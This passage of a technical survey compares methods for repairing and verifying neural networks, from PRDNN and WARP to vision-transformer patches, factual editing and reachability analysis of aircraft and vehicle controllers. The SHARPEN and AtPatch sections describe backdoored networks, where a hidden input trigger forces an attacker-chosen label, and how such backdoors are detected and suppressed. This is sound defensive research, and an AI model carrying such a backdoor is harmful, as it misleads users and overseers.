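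In the last row, with 100 lines and the lower learning rate, fine-tuning generalised 14 points better than PRDNN's last-layer repair, had less drawdown and took about a tenth of the time. The paper understates this result when it says that fine-tuning sometimes generalises slightly better, at the cost of higher drawdown. However, fine-tuning gives no guarantee about the images between the sampled points, and it was very sensitive to its settings. With 50 lines and the higher learning rate, it produced a network barely better than guessing.

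The second comparison uses SqueezeNet, a convolutional network with 727,626 parameters, limited to nine ImageNet classes. It correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary validation images but only 18.6% of 752 photographs that modern networks often misclassify. Both methods corrected every listed image.

| Images corrected | PRDNN drawdown (best layer) | Time | Fine-tuning drawdown (batches of 16) | Time |
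|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1 min 39 s | 8.2 | 9 min 24 s |
| 200 | 1.1 | 2 min 51 s | 9.6 | 26 min 35 s |
| 400 | 5.1 | 4 min 45 s | 11.1 | 1 h 9 min |
| 752 | 5.3 | 8 min 28 s | 13.4 | 2 h 33 min |

The PRDNN results are for the layer with the lowest drawdown out of ten, and finding that layer requires trying all ten. Repairing them in sequence for the 752 images took over four hours, longer than fine-tuning took. Three of the ten attempts produced no repair, because the solver proved that two layers could not be repaired and ran out of time on another. The drawdown set had only about 500 images, so one percentage point is about five images.

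A more restricted form of fine-tuning changed only one layer, penalised large weight changes and stopped early. It caused no drawdown on SqueezeNet, but the repaired network classified at most 28% of the listed images correctly.

REASSURE's developers ran their own comparison, which includes retraining with the original data. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images in per cent.

| Network | Points corrected | Before repair | REASSURE | PRDNN | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
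|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 256 neurons | 100 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 96.1 | 81.9 | 99.0 |
| AlexNet, ten classes | 10 | 83.1 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| AlexNet, ten classes | 50 | 83.1 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 82.1 |

With 50 images on AlexNet, retraining preserved accuracy slightly better than the patches did, but it corrected only 96% of the listed images. Someone who has the original data and doesn't need a proof may gain little from a patch. PRDNN did much worse than on SqueezeNet, losing 14 points of accuracy for 50 images, perhaps partly because it could change only the last layer in this test.

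On ACAS Xu, PRDNN repaired ten two-dimensional slices in 21 seconds. The repaired network handled 5,176 of 5,466 other counterexamples correctly and made no errors on 5,466 inputs that had been correct before. Fine-tuning ran for over an hour and corrected 5,250 of the counterexamples, but introduced 650 new errors. The gentler version of fine-tuning took three seconds. When it changed either of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 counterexamples with less than 1% drawdown, but errors on points sampled from the slices themselves rose from three in the original network to between 10 and 50.

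### Which results carry over between datasets

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy more than provable repair did in nearly all these experiments, on networks with 13,000 to 60 million parameters. The main exception is the fog experiment with a low learning rate, so part of the advantage of provable repair is that it needs less tuning.

Provable repair has not consistently generalised better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning generalised better on foggy digits once it had enough lines, and slightly better on ACAS Xu. The SqueezeNet and AlexNet experiments corrected listed images and didn't measure generalisation. The SqueezeNet photographs have no common feature, so there was no obvious set of similar images to test.

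The best layer to repair also changes with the network. On SqueezeNet, repairing later layers caused less drawdown, and the paper suggests starting with those layers on ImageNet networks. But on the foggy digits, repairing the second layer caused less drawdown than repairing the last. On HCAS, accuracy was 85.6% after PRDNN repaired the first layer and 70.5% after it repaired the last. On the ACAS Xu slices, only the last layer could be repaired.

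These comparisons date from 2021 to 2023, and some newer methods give up proofs to handle more kinds of network and error. SHARPEN, the tool from *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), estimates how much each neuron contributes to an error, then uses an evolutionary search to adjust those that contribute most. Its developers tested it on backdoors, adversarial examples and unfair predictions. They report that it beat competing tools by up to 10.6%, 5.8% and 11.8% respectively on a score that combines repair with preserved accuracy, and that accuracy usually fell by less than two points.

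A SHARPEN repair counts as successful when the measured error falls below a chosen threshold, which does not guarantee correct behavior on untested inputs. In the paper's backdoor example, the tool finds the suspicious neurons by comparing the faulty network with a clean one, but someone who received a faulty network from a third party would rarely have a clean version.

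## Repair of transformers and language models

Repair at listed inputs carries over to transformers fairly well, because a tool can edit a layer near the output without changing the attention layers. Repair over whole regions of inputs is harder to transfer, because the exact methods rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear, and attention is not a piecewise linear function.

### What attention changes

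In a ReLU network, correcting the corners of a linear region corrects everything inside it. Attention has no such regions, because it multiplies queries by keys and both depend on the input. Suppose a score equals x(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1, and must stay below 0.1. The score meets this limit at both ends, where it is 0, but violates it at x = 0.5, where it is 0.25. This is why the region method in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* needs piecewise-linear activation functions, while its method for listed points works with any activation function.

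Editing the parameters inside attention with a linear program is difficult even for a single input, because softmax isn't linear. Suppose two patches have equal scores, so softmax gives each an attention weight of 0.5, and a repair has to raise the first attention weight to 0.9. Adding a to the first score changes its attention weight to 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The slope at a = 0 is 0.25, so a linear approximation predicts that a = 1.6 will give 0.9, but the actual result is 0.83. A second linear step from there gives 0.89, and a third gives 0.90.

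Researchers work around this by editing only a layer after all the attention layers, by taking repeated linear steps and checking the real network after each one, or by replacing the nonlinear parts with bounds that stay valid as the weights change.

### Last-layer repair of vision transformers

*Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) takes the first approach with a tool called PRoViT. The last layer of a vision transformer computes y = vW + b, where v is the list of values the rest of the network produces for an image. As in the earlier output-layer repairs, v stays fixed, so a linear program describes the outputs exactly.

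The last layer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters, maps the 768 values in v to 1,000 ImageNet labels, so it has 769,000 weights and biases. The standard linear program treats all of them as unknowns, which makes it so large that it ran out of memory beyond 700 images. PRoViT changes only the weights and biases for labels in the repair set, so ten such labels give 7,690 unknowns.

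For each image, the new output for the correct label must exceed the new outputs for the other edited labels. It must also exceed all of the original network's outputs for that image. This second condition is stricter than necessary, since the repair may lower the output that was originally highest, so PRoViT can miss a repair that exists.

PRoViT corrected 2,000 images on ViT-B/16 in under 24 minutes, with a drawdown of 0.12%. PRDNN's last-layer repair of AlexNet had a much higher drawdown, even though it repaired only 50 images. Nawas and colleagues also tried last-layer repair on the convolutional networks ResNet152 and VGG19, but it did not work well. The low drawdown therefore seems to depend on the vision transformer at least as much as on the linear program.

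Another variant fine-tunes only the last layer until the network classifies every listed image correctly. This raised accuracy on similar images by 54 points, while fine-tuning all layers raised it by 36. A combined variant runs one round of fine-tuning and then uses the linear program to correct the remaining errors.

Nawas and colleagues also count fine-tuning as provable repair, because it stops only when all the listed images are correct, though it may never stop. By that standard, the proof establishes only what running the repaired network on the 2,000 images and checking the labels would, and it covers no other image. The linear program does, however, keep the weight change small, and it can show that its own constraints have no solution.

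### Repairing an inner layer with WARP

A text classifier with two labels has only 2 × 768 weights in its last layer, which leaves little room to correct many errors at once. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits the 768 × 768 layer before it. Like the last layer, this layer comes after all the attention layers, but there is an activation function between its weights and the outputs. This function is ReLU in the language model DistilBERT and tanh in its larger relative BERT.

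WARP works with the gap, the output for the correct label minus the highest other output. If β lists the unknowns in the weight change and aᵢ lists the slopes of sentence i's gap with respect to them, then the new gap is approximately gapᵢ + aᵢ·β. The tool solves this quadratic program:

minimise (ρ/2)‖β‖² + λ Σ ξᵢ

subject to:

- gapᵢ + aᵢ·β + ξᵢ ≥ 1 and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every sentence to be corrected
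- gapⱼ + aⱼ·β ≥ 0.3 for every sentence that must keep its label.

The constants ρ and λ set the penalties for large weight changes and for missed targets, and each ξᵢ allows a correction to fall short at first. The problem is convex, so a solver can find its minimum in polynomial time. WARP then applies the change and computes the actual gaps. If any sentence to be corrected has a gap below 1, WARP linearises again at the new weights. The main experiments took four to six rounds and 9 to 77 seconds.

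WARP may first briefly fine-tune the last two layers on eight other examples, because in some networks changes to the edited layer barely affect the gaps.

Hsu and colleagues tested WARP on BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, and DistilBERT, which has about 66 million. The tasks were SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and RTE, which involves determining whether one text follows from another. The errors to be repaired came from AdvGLUE, a collection of examples altered to mislead language models. The table gives accuracy in per cent and compares WARP with fine-tuning all layers. Both methods corrected every listed example.

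| Task and model | Errors to correct | Ordinary text: before | WARP | Fine-tuning | New attacks: before | WARP | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 108 | 98.2 | 91.4 | 93.6 | 22.3 | 69.0 | 50.2 |
| SST-2, BERT | 105 | 98.5 | 92.7 | 93.8 | 23.2 | 64.7 | 56.7 |
| RTE, DistilBERT | 47 | 99.2 | 83.8 | 80.8 | 37.4 | 44.1 | 36.3 |
| RTE, BERT | 50 | 99.0 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 39.3 | 47.9 | 40.1 |

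The "before" figures for ordinary text are high because these test sets contain only examples that the network classified correctly just before the quadratic program ran. The sets measure drawdown rather than overall accuracy on ordinary text.

WARP generalised better to new attacks in all four cases, but it lost between 6 and 15 points of accuracy on ordinary text. The benefit on RTE is doubtful because the task has two labels, so accuracies of 44% and 48% are worse than random guessing.

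LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains two small matrices instead of a whole layer, had much less drawdown, at most about two points, but corrected only 46% to 92% of the listed errors. Hsu and colleagues say this comparison isolates the optimisation method because WARP and LoRA both have 3,072 unknowns. By their own formula, WARP has 2 × 768 = 1,536, half as many as LoRA, so the comparison is less controlled than they suggest.

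Repair depends heavily on the sentences that must keep their labels. The next table shows how the results for DistilBERT on SST-2 changed as the number of these sentences grew.

| Protected sentences | Accuracy on ordinary text | Accuracy on new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% |

With no protected sentences, the network got almost every ordinary review wrong, probably because reversing every answer corrects every error when there are only two labels, and the quadratic program has no constraint preventing this. This is an extreme case of the side effects of minimal repair described earlier.

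### What WARP guarantees

The first guarantee, that every listed error is corrected with a gap of at least 1, is exact because the tool checks the real network before it stops. The guarantee for protected sentences is not exact, because it relies on the linear approximation. On SST-2, 798 of the 800 protected sentences kept a gap of 0.3 in DistilBERT and 786 did in BERT, though all 800 kept the right label in both models.

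WARP also gives each corrected sentence a radius within which its label can't change:

radius = gap / (2L), with L = ‖W‖ · ‖W_c‖,

where W is the edited layer, W_c is the last layer and the norms limit how much each can stretch a change in its input. This is the Lipschitz argument from certified training, applied to two layers only. The radius is a distance between the vectors that enter the edited layer, after the attention layers have done their work. Changing one word can move that vector a long way, and nothing in the certificate limits how far.

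Real attacks fall far outside the radius. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the median distance from an attacked sentence to the nearest corrected one was 37 times the radius. Only five of 1,207 attacked sentences were within 20 times the radius of a corrected one.

Hsu and colleagues argue that true robustness is much greater than certified. They added random vectors of growing length to each corrected sentence's vector, with 1,000 draws per sentence. The label first changed at a median of 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT. But random vectors are a weak attack in 768 dimensions. Even the best of 1,000 draws typically has only about 12% of its length pointing towards a given flat boundary, so this test would overestimate the distance to that boundary by a factor of eight or nine. DistilBERT's true safe distance could therefore be only about three times the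 certified radius.

### Editing with relaxed bounds

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PREPARED, a method for the harder goal of guaranteeing acceptable outputs for every input in a polytope. Where a verifier computes bounds for fixed weights, PREPARED expresses the bounds as functions of the new weights, then searches for a small weight change that lets the bounds prove the specification.

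A simple version with intervals shows why this can work. Suppose an input x lies between 2.5 and 3.5, and its weight w is a variable in the repair. Any number s that satisfies s ≤ 2.5w and s ≤ 3.5w is a lower bound on wx, whatever the sign of w, and both conditions are linear in w. Each neuron needs two such conditions per input value, so a neuron that takes a whole MNIST image as input needs 1,568, far fewer than the number of corners of the box.

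In the two-input network, this is enough to give label 1 to the whole square with ε = 0.5 around ⟨3, 4⟩. If no first-layer weight changes by more than d, the best possible lower bound on z₁ is 7d − 6.5. This bound is positive once d exceeds about 0.93, and the same d can keep z₂ negative. Correcting only the point ⟨3, 4⟩ required a d of 0.71. The repaired network is an ordinary network, and the proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the square.

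Tao and Thakur used PREPARED to edit networks that violated specifications from the verification competition. They also used it to make CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet classifiers and BERT sentiment classifiers locally robust. Of the methods in this section, PREPARED offers the strongest kind of guarantee about outputs, because its guarantee covers inputs that nobody listed.

If the relaxed bounds are too loose, the tool may find no repair even if one exists. For text, the box can also contain points that don't correspond to any sentence, as in safeNLP.

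### Search-based repair with RepTran

*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, July 2026) searches directly for good weights instead of using proofs. It edits the feed-forward part of the last block in ViT-B/16, which has two linear layers with an activation function between them. It looks for neurons that fire strongly on misclassified images and whose activity varies differently on correctly classified ones. It then selects 472 weights connected to these neurons, about 0.01% of the weights in that part. An evolutionary search tries new values for the selected weights and keeps those that correct errors without disturbing correct answers.

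Each of the 18 tests targeted one kind of error, such as often mistaking one class for another, and used 14 to 56 misclassified images from CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. The search corrected an average of 74.7% of errors of the same kind on separate test images, with a range of 14.4% to 95.2%. It also made an average of 1.5% of previously correct answers wrong, and 5.7% in the worst case.

These percentages are calculated from groups of very different sizes. In the best case, RepTran corrected 20 of 21 targeted errors and broke roughly 80 of about 9,100 correct answers. In the test with the most damage, it corrected about 12 of 13 targeted errors and broke around 490 correct answers. Some other errors may have been corrected by chance, so total accuracy may have fallen by less than these counts suggest, but a developer would accept this trade only if the targeted error mattered a lot.

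RepTran did much better than Arachne, an older search-based tool, which corrected 17.1%. Most of that difference came from the number of weights each tool selected. Arachne selected 11 on average, and when Ishimoto and colleagues let it select as many as RepTran, the difference in repair rate was statistically significant in one of eight comparisons.

Ishimoto and colleagues also compared RepTran with PRoViT, after moving PRoViT's edits to the feed-forward part that RepTran edits. The variant that combines fine-tuning with a linear program corrected 5% more errors than RepTran on average and broke 20% fewer correct answers, but took 51% longer. The variant with only a linear program ran out of time on five of the nine TinyImageNet tests. They correctly conclude that no variant beat RepTran on all three measures, although the combined variant fell short only on running time.

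In another of their counts, however, among images broken in all five runs, between 48 and 199 in each group of tests were broken only by the combined variant, usually far more than were broken only by RepTran. RepTran's search is random, so it may simply break different images in each run.

It is also unclear whether the feed-forward part is the best place to edit. *Model Editing for Vision Transformers* finds that attention influences a vision transformer's predictions more strongly and proposes a method that first identifies the attention heads most responsible for an error.

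### Changing attention at run time with AtPatch

*AtPatch* (Weng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) changes a network's attention while the network runs, without changing any weights. It isn't repair in the sense used so far, but it targets some of the same faults: backdoors, where a hidden pattern in the input triggers a label chosen by an attacker, and predictions that change with a person's sex, race or age.

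The idea came from an experiment with a backdoored vision transformer on MNIST. On 100 images where the attack worked, removing the attention paid to the patches containing the trigger left it working on only three. Removing the attention to any other patch left it working on 99.3 images on average.

AtPatch therefore trains a second, small network to detect unusual attention. When this detector flags a patch, AtPatch replaces the attention paid to it with the average from clean inputs and rescales the rest. Suppose three patches have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first averages 0.1 on clean inputs. AtPatch sets the first weight to 0.1 and multiplies the other two by 3 to keep the total at 1, so they become 0.6 and 0.3.

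On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, AtPatch reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from nearly 100% to 0.46% on average and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. A method that removes neurons and then retrains the network lowered accuracy by 15.2%. On census data, AtPatch reduced the share of predictions that changed with a person's age from 19% to 0.11%.

The small loss in performance makes sense because the network behaves exactly as before whenever the detector flags nothing. But the method depends on the detector, which is itself an unverified neural network. A backdoor that produced no unusual attention patterns would probably go undetected.

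### Editing facts in language models

Factual editing changes a language model's answer to a particular prompt, for example after a company replaces its chief executive. ROME, one of the best-known methods, finds a feed-forward layer that helps produce the fact and writes a new association into it with a rank-one update. MEND trains additional networks that turn an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more targeted weight change, but neither method comes with a proof.

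Evans and Tanner's smallest change to one layer is also a rank-one update, u kᵀ/‖k‖², and it shows where side effects come from. Here k is the vector that enters the layer for the edited prompt and u is the change wanted in the layer's output. For any other input vector k′, the output changes by

u · (k·k′)/‖k‖².

The edit leaves the other prompt unchanged at this layer only if k and k′ are at right angles. If they have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, a tenth of the edit also applies to the other prompt. One change of that size may not matter, but after 100 edits in unrelated directions, the unwanted changes typically add up to √100 × 0.1 = 1, the size of a full edit. Practical methods can choose their updates more carefully, but only a limited number of vectors in a single layer can be at right angles to one another.

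Finding the right part of a model to modify is also unreliable. Weng and colleagues cite a 35% success rate for attempts to locate and modify the neurons that store specific knowledge in BERT.

Results for factual editing are hard to compare with those for repair. Researchers give an editing method one prompt with its new answer and test it on paraphrases of that prompt, but they give a repair tool a set of errors and test it on other inputs with the same kind of error. Ishimoto and colleagues therefore left the editing methods ROME and MEND out of their experiments.

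### Proof, size and drawdown

The table compares the four tools with the most directly comparable results.

| Tool | Model | What it had to correct | What is proved | Cost on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRoViT | ViT-B/16, 86 million parameters | 2,000 images | Labels of the listed images | 0.12 points |
| WARP | DistilBERT and BERT, 66 and 110 million | 47 to 108 texts | Labels of the listed texts, and a small radius around their internal vectors | 6 to 15 points |
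| RepTran | ViT-B/16, 86 million | 14 to 56 images per test | Nothing | 0.4% to 5.7% of correct answers |
| AtPatch | Transformers for small images and tables | Backdoors and unfair predictions | Nothing | 0.1% on average for backdoors |

Methods with proofs have both the highest drawdown in the table and, apart from AtPatch's, the lowest. Drawdown seems to depend more on the task, the edited layer and the number of protected inputs than on whether the method has a proof. Methods with and without proofs also overlap in the size of the models they repair.

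The largest transformer in these experiments for proofs about labels is ViT-L/32, which has about 300 million parameters. Nawas and colleagues also repaired it. The largest model overall appears in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025), which applies a tool called ProGrad to the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Even the smallest Llama 3 models have about a billion parameters.

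However, ProGrad's proofs are about gradients, which measure how strongly an output responds to each input value. For the language models, the constraints apply to integrated gradients. This method averages the gradients at steps between a neutral input and the real one, and uses the result to estimate how much each word contributed to the answer. ProGrad changes the weights so that these estimates stay within stated limits for the listed sentences.

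ProGrad can do this at this size because it can freeze all but the last few layers. By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of a factor from the edited layers and a factor from the frozen layers, and the frozen factor is fixed for each listed input. Like APRNN, ProGrad also requires each neuron in the edited layers to stay active or stay inactive, so the repair problem becomes a linear program.

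A constraint on the gradient doesn't determine the label. In the two-input network, the second output near ⟨3, 4⟩ is 2x₁ − x₂. Raising the weight of −1 to 0 would satisfy a constraint that the second input be irrelevant there, but ⟨3, 4⟩ would still get label 2. In Tao and Thakur's Llama 3 example, the model had called a positive film review negative. After the edit, its word shares were close to those of a larger model and it gave the right answer, but the constraint covered only the word shares.

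## Image perturbations and the conditions that aircraft, cars and robots meet

A local robustness proof covers small pixel changes to one image whose correct label is known. A network in a car or an aircraft has to be correct on unlabelled images, including those taken in rain, at an angle or from a camera that has moved. Some researchers have therefore written specifications for realistic changes to an image, and others have verified the whole loop of camera, network and vehicle. These proofs all depend on a model of the camera, the scene or the vehicle, and the verifier can't check whether that model is right.

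### What the box leaves out

Even if a verifier proves a traffic-sign network locally robust around every image in its test set, a photograph of a new sign will almost certainly lie outside the boxes that the proofs cover. Accuracy can also be much lower on new images. Kaulen and colleagues report that the competition's largest traffic-sign network classifies 96.5% of German test images correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though its developers kept only the Belgian and Chinese sign types that also appear in the German dataset.

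A verifier could check each new image while the vehicle is moving. This would show whether a small change to the pixels could change the label, but not whether the label is right.

Realistic changes usually fall outside the box too. If a handwritten digit moves one pixel to the right, a black pixel at the edge of a stroke turns white, so its value changes by nearly 1. An ε of 0.3, which is large for this field, excludes this change. With an ε of 1, the box contains every possible image, so only a network that gives them all the same label could pass.

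### Moving the camera

The MetaRoom benchmark projects a dense three-dimensional point cloud of an indoor scene into images for camera positions within a small range, then takes the lowest and highest value of each pixel. These limits form a box that an ordinary verifier can handle. The box also contains many images that no camera position would produce, because it lets every pixel vary separately.

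Each proof covers only a camera shift of about 10⁻⁵ metres or a turn of about 0.00025 degrees in either direction. The shift range is about 0.02 millimetres wide, so covering one centimetre would take about 500 proofs. Covering one degree of rotation would take about 2,000. Each set of proofs would still apply to only one kind of movement from one viewpoint.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, handle larger movements by calculating how each pixel depends on the camera's position. They work at the aircraft company Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence. Their method is for flat objects, such as traffic signs, road markings and runways. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, which sends the point (u₀, v₀) in one image to

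u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃)

in the other, with a similar formula for v. The camera's movement determines the numbers H. The division produces perspective, which makes distant parts look smaller.

Even a small camera rotation can shift the image by many pixels. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the center pixel of the new image takes its value from a point f·tan ψ from the center of the old one, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a one-degree turn shifts the center of the image by about 17 pixels.

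As the angle grows, a single pixel might go from black to white to grey. The method encloses this curve between straight lines in three steps:

1. It divides the range of angles into parts and fits a line below the curve at sampled angles in each part.
2. It calculates how far the line could rise above the curve between samples. If the two meet at angles 0.1 degrees apart, and the difference between them changes by at most 2 per degree, the line is at most 0.1 too high in between. More samples reduce this error.
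3. It lowers the line by the largest possible error, which makes the bound sound. Upper bounds work the same way.

The verifier then receives bounds for all pixels as functions of the same angle, so it can use some of the relationships between pixels that MetaRoom's box discards.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from earlier competitions on 100 images per dataset. The table shows the percentage of images they could certify. Roll turns the camera around its viewing direction, pitch tilts it up or down, and yaw turns it sideways.

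| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Along x, up to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Along y, up to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Along z, up to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The angles and distances for MNIST and CIFAR-10 don't correspond to a real camera, because the team had to choose a focal length that gave reasonable values. The zeros for traffic signs include 178 timeouts. In the other cases, the network was already wrong or the verifier found a counterexample within the pixel bounds, which are still slightly wider than the set of real views. Certification becomes harder as the angle grows, and on MNIST the certified share fell from 76% for a yaw of up to 1° to zero at 10°.

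The team's aviation example is a network that helps a pilot decide whether to continue an approach by predicting whether the runway is visible. They certified 16% of the test images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. An aircraft flying at 60 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in less than two thousandths of a second. The network's developers had not trained it for robustness, so certified training might improve these figures.

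The method assumes a flat scene, an unobstructed view and known lens distortion. The specification does not cover rain, glare or dirt on the lens.

### Learned image generators

Nobody has a simple formula for how rain changes a photograph. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) therefore uses a generator, a network trained to produce changed versions of an image. If G is the generator, C the classifier, x₀ the original image and y its label, the specification is roughly:

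for all z with ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ r, C(G(x₀, z)) = y.

Here z is a short list of numbers that controls the change. Joining the generator G and C gives one larger network that an ordinary verifier can check. The pixels can change by any amount, as long as the generator can produce the result.

The competition's distribution-shift benchmark uses this method on MNIST, with a generator that slants the digits. The joined network has 792 inputs, 784 for the original image and eight for z. A proof covers every slant the generator can give one digit when z stays within the chosen range.

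The cGAN benchmark does something similar for driving. A generator receives a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the two distances are close. The two networks come from the same training process, so both could have learned the same incorrect appearance for a vehicle at 20 metres, and the proof could still succeed.

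If a generator can't produce some real images, such as wet roads at night, the network may fail on them despite the proof. A generator can also produce images that could never occur, and the verifier may then report counterexamples that don't matter. People can find these unrealistic images by looking at the counterexamples, but the verifier's output doesn't show which real images are missing.

A generator with four inputs can produce only a four-dimensional surface of images, and a real photograph will almost never lie exactly on it. A proof for real photographs would also need to show that each one is close to a generated image and that the network's answer stays acceptable over that distance.

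*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the quality of such a specification depends on how well the generator captures real changes. It recommends that people check the generated changes and the counterexamples. It notes that the classifiers it can verify are smaller than common designs such as ResNet.

An explicit model of the sensor avoids some of these problems. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018), a robot steers by laser scans, and a mathematical model describes how the scanner forms its image. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) explains that the geometry of a camera can be written as a neural network, which a verifier can join to a controller. The assumptions in such models are easier to inspect than the weights of a generator, but the models cover only what their designers included.

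### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) joins an image generator to a controller that steers an aircraft on the ground. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers for other variations in the image, and produces the image the camera would capture. The controller uses that image to choose a steering command.

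This turns a specification about pixels into one about the aircraft. For a small range of positions and headings, the verifier can bound every steering command the controller might give. The equations of motion then determine where the aircraft can go next. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that divided the starting positions and headings into a 128 × 128 grid to verify that the aircraft stays on the runway.

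The proof needed large simplifications. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original camera images were 200 × 360 pixels in colour (216,000 values), but the controller received 8 × 16 pixels in grey (128 values). To make verification easier, the team also replaced its first image generator with a smaller network that imitated it. The proof therefore applies to a substitute controller whose input images come from this smaller network.

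The competition's LinearizeNN benchmark uses the same joined network, but the verifier must show that the steering command stays close to a linear formula within each small region of positions and headings. An analysis of the aircraft's motion can then use the formula plus an error margin instead of the network.

Emergency braking is harder, and *Stochastic World Models* describes the benchmark as still open. One network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a front-facing camera, and a second chooses the braking force 20 times per second. Work from 2025 replaced the camera with a generator and checked a 100 × 100 grid of starting states against every image the generator could produce. Because this is a worst-case test, one implausible image from the generator can be enough to prevent a proof.

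The same paper compares image sources by plotting the perception network's estimates against the true distance or position, for data not used in training. This is a sensible way to judge an image generator, because generated images should lead the network to make the same errors as real ones. But the plots show only the median and the middle half of the estimates, and an accident may depend on a rare image whose estimate falls outside that range.

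### From single answers to a whole encounter

Verifying single answers would not be enough even if the network received perfect measurements. The properties of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance prototype described earlier, restrict the advice a network may give in a certain situation but don't describe what happens after the pilot follows it. Turning left may be good advice now and turning right a moment later, but an aircraft that keeps switching between them barely leaves its course.

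The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes a related system, VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and gives new advice every second. In the benchmark, the pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another aircraft and is descending towards its altitude. The vertical distance must be above 100 feet at each second for the next ten seconds.

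If the aircraft descends at s feet per second and the pilot immediately pulls up with acceleration a, the vertical distance after k seconds is

d(k) = d(0) − s·k + a·k²/2.

If the advice is "do not descend" or an ordinary climb, the benchmark lets the pilot accelerate at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The two strengthened climb advisories allow only g/3. The table applies the formula to a starting distance of 129 feet, assuming the network gives the right advice at once. It shows the smallest distance in feet at any whole second.

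| Descent speed | Weakest response (g/4) | Middle response (7g/24) | Strongest response (g/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | 106.1 | 108.8 | 111.5 |
| 22.5 ft/s | 97.7 | 102.8 | 105.5 |
| 25.5 ft/s | 88.7 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| 28.5 ft/s | 79.4 | 85.8 | 91.8 |

The competition's results match this table. When the pilot always responded in the worst permitted way, two tools proved the specification at 19.5 feet per second and found violations at the three higher speeds. With the middle response, three tools proved it at 19.5 and 22.5 and found violations at the other two.

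At 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other from some starting positions even with the strongest response. No advice could have met the specification in those cases, so these violations can't be used to judge the quality of the networks.

The violations aren't near mid-air collisions, which the benchmark defines as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. During the ten seconds that the benchmark checks, the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

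### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis follows a set of states through a network's repeated decisions. It begins with all permitted starting states and bounds the network's outputs for them. It then uses the equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the process from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

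The bounds can grow at every step, even if the real system converges. Suppose a car is within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and at each step the network moves it back by half its distance from the centre. After one step, it is at most 0.5 metres away. But plain intervals put the position in [−1, 1] and the correction in [−0.5, 0.5], and subtracting them gives [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the interval bound is 58 metres, while the car is within a millimetre of the centre.

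The tools therefore store formulas that relate each state to the starting state. CROWN-Reach, from the α,β-CROWN team, combines CROWN's linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the vehicle, which are polynomials with an interval for the error. CORA uses sets described by polynomials. Tools can also split the starting states into smaller sets and analyse each separately.

A safety result that covers ten seconds doesn't apply after that. The cersyve benchmark instead uses safety certificates, which are networks that mark a set of states as safe. The verifier has to show that every marked state meets the safety constraint and that the system always moves from one marked state to another. If both are true, the system stays safe indefinitely under the model of its motion. The nine control tasks in cersyve have states of only two to six numbers.

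### The 2026 results for control loops

The 2026 ARCH competition for systems with neural network controllers had four participating tools and 12 benchmarks. Some benchmarks have several versions, so a tool can report more than 12 results. The table gives the number of results in each tool's own list.

| Tool | Results | Proved | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
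| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

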